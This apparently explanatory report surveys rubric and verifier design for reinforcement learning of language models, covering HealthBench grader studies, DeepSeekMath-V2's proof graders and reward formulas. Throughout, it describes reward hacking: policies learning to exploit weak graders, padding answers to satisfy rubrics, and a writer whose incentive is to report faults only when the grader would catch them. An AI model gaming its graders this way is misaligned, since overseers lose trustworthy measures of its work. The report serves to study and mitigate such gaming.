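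In a smaller experiment, HealthBench was itself the training target. The policy learned from about 3,500 of the HealthBench prompts, and the researchers tested it on 1,000 others. The grader always gave one overall mark, but the information it received varied:

| What the grader saw besides the response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
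| A physician's rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the improvement came from giving the grader expert knowledge in any form. A reference answer alone added 7.8 points to the plain mark, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer did only about as well as a reference answer alone. The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers, so people may not need to write criteria by hand where good answers already exist.

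Rubrics also made weaker graders more useful. When Gunjal and colleagues repeated the training with graders of several sizes, the resulting policies scored between 25.0% and 27.9% with rubrics, and between 22.0% and 25.4% without them.

However, GPT-4o-mini was the grader both in training and in the main HealthBench test, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would also have scored higher on the test. This is less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond, whose questions have an answer key, but the gain there was much smaller.

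### Marking the same work with stronger graders

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, tested whether gains from rubrics remain when other graders mark the work. They trained four policies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two in medicine and two in science. In each field, GPT-4o-mini graded one policy during training, and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open-weight model, graded the other. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same responses against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training.

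On responses from the starting model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected:

| Field | Training grader | Share of new credit that the panel rejected |
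|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, all three panel models rejected about two thirds of the new credit, judging that the responses had not done what they were credited for. Yet on the starting model's responses, the weak grader had wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria. As with the checker that accepted any answer containing "python", the error rate at the start was a poor guide to what training would do. The researchers repeated the weak-grader medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the rejected share grew by about 25 percentage points each time.

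Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these wrong credits into three types of roughly equal size. In the first, the response met only part of a criterion that required several things. In the second, the grader treated something as stated when the response had at most implied it. In the third, the grader accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, with nearly the same split among the three types.

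In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) found that graders often give credit for missing content. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon also took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%.

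Within a GRPO group, one such mistake can be enough to make training encourage a response that it should discourage.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested their two medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with GPT-4.1 grading the responses. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. These figures imply a starting score of about 0.23, so the final gain was about 0.085 with the strong grader and 0.045 with the weak one.

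The more accurate grader therefore removed false gains and added real ones, at least as measured by HealthBench. Developers also benefit from the accuracy that overseers want in a grader.

Developers still use weak graders partly because they are cheaper. Each medical run required about a million gradings, with 16 answers per prompt and five passes through 12,519 prompts. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used its stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only for occasional tests because it cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. Making accurate grading cheaper could improve trained models even if the best available grader stayed the same.

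The evidence for these conclusions has some limits. The panel's verdicts are a second opinion, and its three models could share blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with about 3,200 expert judgments in each field, using an agreement score on which 100 is perfect. The panel models scored 79 to 81, and GPT-4o-mini scored 74 to 76. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader, scored 80, so it matched human experts about as well as the panel did. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so chance may explain some of the difference between the runs.

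### What a rubric leaves out

A grader can apply a rubric perfectly and still reward a poor response if no criterion covers what is wrong with it. Suppose a rubric lists ten facts of equal weight and has no criterion for false claims or length. A short answer that states six of the facts and nothing false earns 0.6. A long answer that states eight, along with four false claims and several paragraphs of padding, earns 0.8.

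Something similar seems to have happened in the medical run with the strong grader. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained policy's responses with the starting model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses scored 1.07 points higher than the starting model's on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness. They were also 2.8 times as long.

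The researchers' best explanation is that rubrics mostly list things to include. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% was for avoiding something undesirable or for claims whose truth the grader had to check. During training, the share of criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second.

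It is easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could mislead. Gunjal and colleagues saw a sign of this earlier, when removing the pitfall criteria left their HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggested that models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. Safety criteria can have the same weakness. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that the response should recommend seeing a healthcare provider. A policy can meet it by adding the same sentence to every answer, without reasoning about the patient's safety.

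A better grader still helped somewhat. In medicine, overall quality judged without rubrics fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. But even the best of the four policies won 37.6% of its comparisons with the starting model.

The judgments without rubrics were not entirely neutral either, because the panel had instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate response to a longer one with several errors. Mahmoud and colleagues also note that their evidence on presence criteria is correlational and doesn't establish the cause.

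This result is in some tension with the HealthBench score, which rose in the same run. HealthBench puts 76.1% of its weight on presence criteria, so a policy can score well by including more material. The medical policy probably got better at including what physicians look for, but its answers became worse to read and less accurate. Whether that is progress depends on who will use the answers. Either way, a higher HealthBench score alone is weak evidence that a model gives better medical advice.

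### Stopping before the gains turn false

One remedy is to stop training at the right time. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the models' answers to separate test questions. In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%.

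Their own remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. The same remaining criteria apply to all 16 answers to a prompt, so their rewards are still comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded less reliably. Late in training, this raised the average score Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA, a set of questions about academic research. On HealthBench-Hard, the most difficult part of HealthBench, the largest gain for any model was 3 points.

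Dropping criteria mostly slowed the decline, however, and made little difference to the peak score. The ordinary ResearchQA run had peaked at 67.5%, and a developer who stopped there would have had a much better model than the one random dropping produced late in the run. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training reward keeps rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a useful signal in the policy's own probabilities, which can be calculated without a second grader. They show the policy the rubric, collect ten answers, and measure how much less probable those answers would be if the policy had not seen the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's marks.

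In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study the same problem by planting known biases in a grader. Since they know what the policy might exploit, they can identify when exploitation begins and test whether an AI agent can find that point in the training logs.

### Changing the rubric

Developers can also look for missing criteria before training starts. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write responses that meet every criterion but are still bad. In the paper's simplest example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it gets full marks because the rubric covers only the capital's name. A second model confirms the defect, and a third rewrites the rubric so that the response no longer passes. The process repeats for up to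 seven rounds. Scoring with the repaired rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass. The repaired rubrics also led to the best trained policy in 13 of 15 comparisons.

Mistakes may be easier to list once the policy has begun to make them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) argues that a rubric can reward only what its writers thought to include. Its method keeps a reward model fitted to human preferences as the main source of reward and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses, looks for habits that the reward model seems to reward, and can write a new penalty. A response loses 0.5 for each penalty that applies to it.

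Without the penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to include "galactic". With them, the final score on a separate counselling test was 3.80 instead of 3.37, and the best score during training was 3.92 instead of 3.69. The penalties therefore raised the model's peak performance and reduced its later decline.

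Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric revises the rubric during training. It makes credit harder to earn by counting only the lowest of three scores that the grader gives for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. After each training stage, criteria that the policy often fails gain weight, and a model rewrites an unclear criterion. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". Fan and Yoon accept a rewrite only if it brings the grader closer to a reference panel's judgments and a separate review finds that the requirement has not changed.

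Fan and Yoon tested three models on PubMedQA, where medical research questions have known answers of yes, no or maybe, so a grader's opinion cannot inflate the score. MetaRubric raised accuracy by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points compared with ordinary GRPO and a static grader. But the gains were only 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points when each model was compared with the best result from other versions of the training algorithm, which did not revise the rubric, and Fan and Yoon ran each configuration once.

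The final rubric also helped little without the process that produced it. Retraining a 4-billion-parameter model with that rubric raised its accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard from 8.83 to 9.04, compared with 10.56 for ordinary GRPO and 13.02 for the full method. A rubric that addresses the mistakes a policy makes late in training may work poorly for a policy that is just starting.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, keep the criteria fixed but introduce them one at a time. When they trained on a single story-writing criterion, such as character development, overall quality improved for about 100 steps and then fell, while performance on that criterion kept improving. So they add a new criterion every 100 steps, giving the newest half the weight and splitting the rest equally among the earlier ones.

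The grader in this method is a frozen copy of the starting model, which is no stronger than the policy. It compares two responses at a time, and each response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This takes a lot of compute, since eight responses form 28 pairs and 13 criteria would require 364 comparisons per prompt. But even a small model seems to find it easier to choose the better of two stories than to write one, and the method relies on this form of the generation-verification gap.

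Motwani and colleagues have some of the best evidence that gains outside mathematics and code can be real, because people judged the results. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The annotators did not compare the trained model with one trained with a fixed rubric. In a separate test judged by GPT-5.2, the new method won 73.9% of comparisons with the original model, and the fixed-rubric method won 57.5%.

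The method also improved HealthBench scores by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the researchers' version of Rubrics as Rewards. However, the researchers derived their 13 health criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, and criteria written for each prompt did almost as well, improving scores by 13.5%. The health result is therefore less convincing than the one for stories. Still, a developer can evidently get real gains from a modest grader if the comparisons are easy enough for it and the criteria change before the policy learns to exploit them.

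### Giving some criteria to a program

Many rubrics contain criteria that don't need a grader's opinion. If a question about a photograph of a clock asks for the time, a program can compare the answer with the correct one, while a grader judges the explanation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) divides the work this way for questions about images. A language model extracts the relevant value from the response without seeing the correct answer, so it can't copy that answer by mistake. A program then compares the value with the correct answer. A grader handles the remaining criteria without seeing the image, because otherwise it might work out the answer itself and credit the response for it. Programs could score about 61% of the criteria in the data used to train and test the grader.

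They also changed the scoring so that failing any essential criterion makes the reward zero. Under this rule, the bicarbonate answer with the wrong dose would earn 0 instead of 0.81.

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three datasets and tested it on 15 benchmarks. Its average score was 73.5 before training, 76.4 to 77.4 after ordinary RLVR, and 77.7 to 78.2 after training with the new method. The new method's gain over RLVR was 0.8 to 1.7 points. This resembles the result for mathematics, where improving a checker that already worked added much less than having one in the first place.

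The program's contribution was hard to see on ordinary responses, where scoring was 95.0% accurate with it and 95.3% without it. It was clearer on responses that Yu and colleagues wrote to deserve no credit. With the program, the grader wrongly gave credit to 11.5% of responses that contained no final answer, compared with 15.1% without it. For responses designed to fool the grader, the rates were 18.0% with the program and 21.2% without it. A developer who tested only on ordinary responses would have seen no reason to include the program, and a policy could then have learned to exploit the additional errors.

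## How is a model trained to grade work that has no answer key?

Most graders in the rubric experiments were general-purpose chat models that researchers used without further training. A developer can also train a model specifically to grade. People first mark a sample of the work, and reinforcement learning then rewards the grader for giving the same marks. The human marks serve as an answer key for grading, even though the work itself has none, so the grader can learn by comparing its numerical mark with the human one.

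Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are a good test of this idea. Lean can't check them because it accepts only proofs written in its own language. A prose proof may run to several pages, has no final number to compare with an answer key, and can fail because of a single unjustified step. But experts usually agree about whether a proof is correct, so their marks are a fairly reliable target for training a grader. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs and then used it to train a model to write them.

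### Learning to give the marks experts give

DeepSeek had found that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. Training needs a model to be better at checking work than at producing it, and for proofs there was hardly any difference.

To create a set of graded proofs, DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from a website of mathematics competitions, favouring those that ask for a proof. One of its existing models wrote the proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first attempts were short and full of errors. Mathematicians then marked a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0.

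The grader reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of any faults, and finishes with a mark. It has no reference solution to compare the proof with. If its response is in the required format, its reward is:

reward = 1 − |grader's mark − expert's mark|

If the expert gave 0, a grader that also gives 0 earns 1, a grader that gives 0.5 earns 0.5, and a grader that gives 1 earns nothing.

This reward depends only on the mark, so the grader can earn it with a wrong analysis. Suppose step 6 of a proof divides by a number that might be zero, and the expert gives the proof 0. The grader misses this error, wrongly claims that step 2 is mistaken, and also gives 0. It earns the full reward, and training reinforces the false claim along with the correct mark. Anyone who used the analysis to repair the proof would change a sound step and leave the real error in place.

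### A second grader to check the faults

DeepSeek therefore had mathematicians mark the grader's analyses as well, based on whether the reported faults existed and justified the grader's mark. It used these judgments to train a second grader, which it calls a meta-verifier. The first grader's reward became its agreement with the expert multiplied by the second grader's score for its analysis, so an analysis that scored 0 earned nothing, even if the mark was right.

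On proofs set aside for testing, the average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as accurate as before. However, the second grader gave these quality scores, and the first grader had been trained to raise them, so some of the improvement may come from analyses that merely convince the second grader. Mahmoud and colleagues saw this happen with rubrics, where a weak grader gave more and more credit that stronger models rejected. Shao and colleagues do not report expert scores for the same analyses.

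The second grader should still be fairly reliable, because checking a reported fault means examining only the step in question, while finding one may mean examining every line of a proof. DeepSeek also found that models needed fewer examples to learn this checking task. It then trained the first grader on both tasks, so that one model could mark proofs and check the resulting analyses.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

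The proof writer started from the grader's parameters and trained with GRPO, with the grader's mark as the basis of its reward. DeepSeek noticed that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if a separate grader could easily find flaws. So it required every response to contain a proof and a self-assessment, and rewarded both:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

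The proof score is the grader's mark. The self-assessment score is 1 minus the difference between the writer's mark and the grader's, multiplied by the quality of the written analysis. If the analysis is of perfect quality, the possible rewards are:

| Grader's mark for the proof | Writer marks it 1 | Writer marks it 0.5 | Writer marks it 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
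| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A failed proof can earn 0.24 if the writer marks it 0, but it earns nothing if the writer marks it 1. This doesn't encourage deliberate failure, because a proof that the grader accepts earns at least 0.76 whatever mark the writer gives it. The writer's best strategy is to find and repair as many faults as possible before finishing, and to report any that remain.

With self-assessment, the writer can learn to recognise failure from problems that are too hard for it, which would otherwise provide no training signal. Suppose all eight proofs in a group fail. Two are self-assessed as failures and earn 0.24, and six are self-assessed as successes and earn 0. The mean is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.104. Under the GRPO formula given earlier, the two honest responses have an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. These are the same advantages as for two right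 answers out of eight, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the smaller size of the rewards.

But the formula rewards a best guess and gives no credit for expressing the right amount of doubt. Suppose the writer's proof has a 60% chance of getting 1 and a 40% chance of getting 0. If the analysis is equally good, a self-assigned mark of 1 earns 0.144 on average, 0.5 earns 0.12 and 0 earns 0.096. The writer therefore does best by claiming the proof is complete whenever it is more likely than not to get 1.

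"Honest" also means only that the writer's score matches the grader's. If the writer finds a fatal error that the grader missed, marking the proof 0 will reduce its reward from 1.00 to 0.76 at most. The writer therefore has an incentive to report a mistake only if the grader detects it too.

### Replacing human marks with repeated grading

As the writer improved, its proofs contained subtler mistakes, and the grader was more likely to miss them on a single reading. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) helps explain why a grader needs further training at this point. It distinguishes between *simple* verifiers, which learn from a random sample of labelled reasoning, and *trustable* verifiers, which never accept a faulty argument. A simple verifier should do well on reasoning that resembles its sample, but training a policy against it changes the reasoning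 it judges, so this assurance gradually stops applying. The paper proves that a trustable verifier can be learned from correct solutions to random problems, but only if the number of possible reasoning steps is finite.

DeepSeek's grader learned from a sample, so DeepSeek kept updating it with marks for the writer's newest proofs. Human marking became slower as the problems got harder and the errors less obvious. At first, DeepSeek ran the grader several times on each proof to point out possible faults to human reviewers. It then automated the whole procedure:

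1. The grader writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. The second grader reviews each analysis that reports a fault, again several times. The analysis counts only if most of these reviews confirm its findings.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof the lowest mark that any analysis gave it, that becomes its label. If no reported fault survives review, the label is 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

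Suppose the grader detects a particular error in only 10% of its readings. If the readings are independent, the chance that at least one detects the error is 81% with 16 readings and 99.9% with 64. False alarms build up in the same way. If the grader reports a nonexistent fault in 10% of its readings of a correct proof, 64 readings will almost certainly include at least one false alarm. Repeated grading therefore depends on the second grader to remove false alarms.

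In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely. DeepSeek reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments but gives no figure. The readings also come from a single model, so they are not really independent. If the grader always misses a type of error, more readings won't help. A proof with only that type of error will get a label of 1, and the next version of the grader will be trained to accept it.

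Even so, the procedure shifts the limit on this kind of training from experts' time to computing power. Experts had to mark proofs and analyses in the early rounds, but by the end DeepSeek could produce new labels without them.

### Which results experts checked

Experts marked some of the final system's work, and DeepSeek's own grader marked the rest:

| Test | Result | Marked by |
|---|---|---|
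| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google's Deep Think olympiad model on the basic half, close to it on the advanced half | Experts |
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's grader |
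| 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist | Scores rose as the writer revised its proofs | DeepSeek's grader |

The results marked by experts are much stronger evidence than those marked by the model's own grader. The best human score on the 2024 Putnam was 90. In the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini, only DeepSeek's model had trained to score well with the grader that marked the test, which gave it an advantage. On the shortlist problems, a rising score shows that the writer can revise its work to score better with its grader, but a mathematician might not agree that every revision was an improvement.

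The three competition results also took a lot of search. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses in total. In each round, it paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight of its analyses, preferring those that had found faults, and wrote a revised proof for each pair, producing 512 new proofs. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds.

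As with AlphaProof and Lean, part of the grader's value comes from picking out good attempts after training. None of DeepSeek's tests compares the final system with the same base model trained without the improved grader, so it is hard to tell how much the grader improved the writer's own ability. The Putnam and Chinese problems had also been public for about a year, and related material could have been in the training data.

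Still, the system solved 20 of the 24 competition problems completely, and the proofs that experts accepted had all passed the grader's 64 readings. On the other four, the writer usually identified the real faults in its proofs. The sample is small, but it suggests that a grader can be accurate enough to direct a long search in a subject where no program could check the work.

### What is known about OpenAI's grader

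OpenAI achieved a similar olympiad result a few months earlier but has disclosed much less about its method. In July 2025, it announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools, in the two 4.5-hour sessions that contestants get. Three former medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on the scores, according to the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

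In another post Willison quoted, OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had declined an invitation to a Lean version of the contest because it was working on general reasoning in natural language. Sequoia Capital's interview with the team, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, describes the approach as general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify.

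Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) has the clearest statement about a grader. OpenAI team member Sheryl Hsu said that "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" contributed a lot to the success, as did working on hard problems for a long time. She also said that colleagues were applying these methods beyond mathematics and that GPT-5 did not include them. She did not explain how the grading worked or whether OpenAI used anything like DeepSeek's second grader.

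Press reports go further. In August 2025, The Information published an article headlined *Why 'Universal Verifiers' Are OpenAI's Secret Weapon*. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which draws on The Information's reporting, says OpenAI was increasingly relying on a "universal verifier" that rates responses automatically, even in creative writing, and had used it in the olympiad model.

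Hsu's remarks support part of this account, since OpenAI evidently had some way to grade proofs and planned to use it more widely. They do not show that a single grader worked across every subject. No public technical description of the system appears to exist, and "universal verifier" could mean anything from a specially trained grader to a strong general model with a different rubric for each task. The olympiad is also an unusually favourable case for grading, because experts agree about proofs far more than about stories.

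Researchers elsewhere have published systems with similar names, but these are narrower. *The Universal Verifier for Agent Benchmarks*, by researchers at Microsoft, describes a system that judges from screenshots whether an AI agent operating a computer has completed its task. The system scores the agent's actions separately from the outcome, and distinguishes failures the agent could have avoided from those it could not. Its rate of false acceptances is reportedly close to zero, compared with at least 22% for one earlier grader and at least 45% for another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues deal with images. In *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner*, they tested existing vision models on 16 kinds of visual checking, and the models did poorly on all of them.

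### Kimi K2's judgments of its own work

The Chinese company Moonshot AI described a different method in its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, an open-weight model. For tasks without a checker, the model writes several responses and grades them itself by comparing them in pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics express general values for an assistant, others forbid common tricks such as opening with praise for the user's question, and people write the rest for particular kinds of task.

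A model that grades itself could easily drift towards rewarding its own habits. To limit this, Moonshot keeps training the grader on the policy's latest attempts at tasks that do have a checker. It hopes that learning to recognise good work on these tasks will also make the grader better at judging work that can't be checked. DeepSeek instead made its grader accurate by using expert marks on the same kind of work it grades.

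Moonshot's report does not separately measure how much this method contributed to Kimi K2's performance. It warns that the rubrics may favour responses that sound confident, even on ambiguous or subjective questions.

### When there is a reference answer but no checker

Many questions in law, medicine or economics have a known answer that a program cannot easily compare with a response, but a grader can make the comparison. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a 7-billion-parameter grader to compare free-form answers with references and give partial scores. A policy of the same size, trained against this grader, outperformed the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by 8.6%. The larger model did not receive this training, so the result shows that the training worked well but doesn't isolate the effect of the grader.

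Even this easier task involves judgment. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) points out that 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π may or may not count as the same answer, depending on the question. Its system collects a grader's recurring mistakes and turns them into written rules. It adds a rule to the grader's code or instructions only after replaying earlier cases to check that the change doesn't cause new mistakes on them.

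Training can also use the policy's own probabilities instead of a separate grader. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called VeriFree that does this. The policy reads a question and writes its reasoning, then the training software inserts the reference answer where the policy's answer would go. The reward is the probability that the policy would have written the reference answer after that reasoning.

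For example, suppose the reference answer is "6", and after a certain piece of reasoning the policy would answer "6" 70% of the time. Under ordinary RLVR, the policy samples an answer and gets a reward of 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest. VeriFree gives 0.7 every time. The average is the same, but the reward no longer depends on which answer is sampled. Zhou and colleagues prove that if only one answer string is correct, VeriFree has the same objective as RLVR with less random variation. VeriFree can also distinguish between attempts that RLVR would mark wrong, since one may make the right answer more likely than another.

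VeriFree also trains the policy to write the reference answer, but gives this training less weight when the policy's reasoning makes that answer improbable. Some earlier methods always gave it full weight, so if the reasoning ended with seven apples and the reference answer was six, they still trained the policy to answer "6". This could teach the policy to ignore its own reasoning.

With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, VeriFree raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with a small specialised grader raised it to 65.9%. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two methods were practically equal, at 46.9% and 47.0%. So VeriFree's main advantages over a grader are that it is simpler and takes less computing power.

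VeriFree has trouble with long answers because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so one unlikely token can make the product very small. Zhou and colleagues used only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities instead. In its example, the three tokens of one answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and those of another have 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference, but the averages are 0.54 and 0.55.

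RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer would get without reasoning, and sets the reward to zero if reasoning makes the answer less likely. If the model gives the reference answer's tokens an average probability of 0.80 without reasoning and 0.85 with it, the reward is only 0.05.

Yu and colleagues tested models trained in several ways from Qwen2.5-7B on seven tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

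| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 40.9 |
| VeriFree | 49.4 |
| Small specialised grader | 52.0 |
| Rule-based checker | 52.6 |
| RLPR | 53.6 |

Replacing the average probability with the product lowered RLPR's score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4 to 33.5. RLPR also raised a Llama model's average score from 35.6 to 42.3, while a rule-based checker raised it to 38.5. The Llama result matters because random rewards can produce misleading gains on Qwen.

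VeriFree did better than a grader in its developers' tests but worse when Yu and colleagues reproduced it with a different base model. Yu and colleagues also found that VeriFree was sensitive to prompt wording, which may explain part of the disagreement. The differences between the better methods are small, and the training data was not identical.

VeriFree and RLPR remove the grader but still need the answer key. They work best if a correct response must end with something close to the reference answer. A theorem may have several very different proofs, and a valid proof would receive little reward if it differed too much from the reference. Both methods, like ordinary answer matching, also leave the reasoning unchecked. DeepSeek's approach avoids both problems, but it needs experts to mark enough work to start training the grader.

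### Learning to grade can improve solving

Training a model to grade work might also make it better at doing the work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. In ordinary training, each model was rewarded for solving mathematics problems. In the alternative, the model wrote solutions and a checker labelled them right or wrong, but the model was rewarded only for judging correctly whether a given solution was right. The researchers left out problems on which every attempt had failed, and used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions so that the model could not succeed by always giving the same verdict.

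After 1,000 steps of either kind of training, the models solved about the same share of problems on six mathematics tests:

| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens per response, trained to solve | Tokens per response, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

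The largest model trained to judge needed only about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained to solve. Chen and colleagues think it had become better at recognising when its current solution was likely to be wrong, and so did fewer checks that made no difference. Results varied around the averages, however, and on the 2025 AIME the 7-billion-parameter model solved 11.7% of the problems after learning to judge, compared with 18.1% after learning to solve.

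Chen and colleagues also argue that the reverse does not hold, and that learning to solve does little for a model's ability to judge. Their evidence is strongest in the smallest model, whose accuracy at judging another model's solutions was 45.6% before training, 46.0% after learning to solve and 62.3% after learning to judge. But the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 64.5% to 68.8% after learning to solve, almost as much as the 69.5% it reached after learning to judge. The asymmetry may therefore shrink as models get larger.

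The researchers then combined the two kinds of training, either by teaching a model to judge before teaching it to solve or by alternating between the two. Both approaches improved solving more than training on solving alone. This fits DeepSeek's decision to start its proof writer from the grader's parameters, although DeepSeek did not test that choice separately.

If the finding holds for larger models, a developer who trains a grader could get a better problem-solver from the same training run, even without using the grader's scores to train another model. But the evidence so far comes from small models and mathematics problems, and answer keys supplied every label in the experiment.

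## How are long software tasks graded, and how much do laboratories spend on it?

A grader can read a proof from start to finish, but a coding agent, a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line, may run for hours and produce an entire program. The person who requested the program probably never listed everything it should do, so no set of tests covers all of it. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that checking such work reliably has become harder than producing it, the reverse of the usual generation-verification gap.

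### Three demands on a verifier

The Qwen team judges verifiers by three qualities. *Scalability* means that a verifier can score work cheaply enough for a training run. *Faithfulness* is how much of what the user wanted the score reflects. *Robustness* means that the score stays faithful on unusual work, and as the policy gets better at exploiting mistakes. In the team's view, each of the common verifiers has only two of these qualities:

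| Verifier | Scalable? | Faithful? | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Yes | No, it covers a thin layer of what the user wanted | Relatively |
| Grading model | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger policy learns to exploit it |
| Human expert | No | Yes | Yes |

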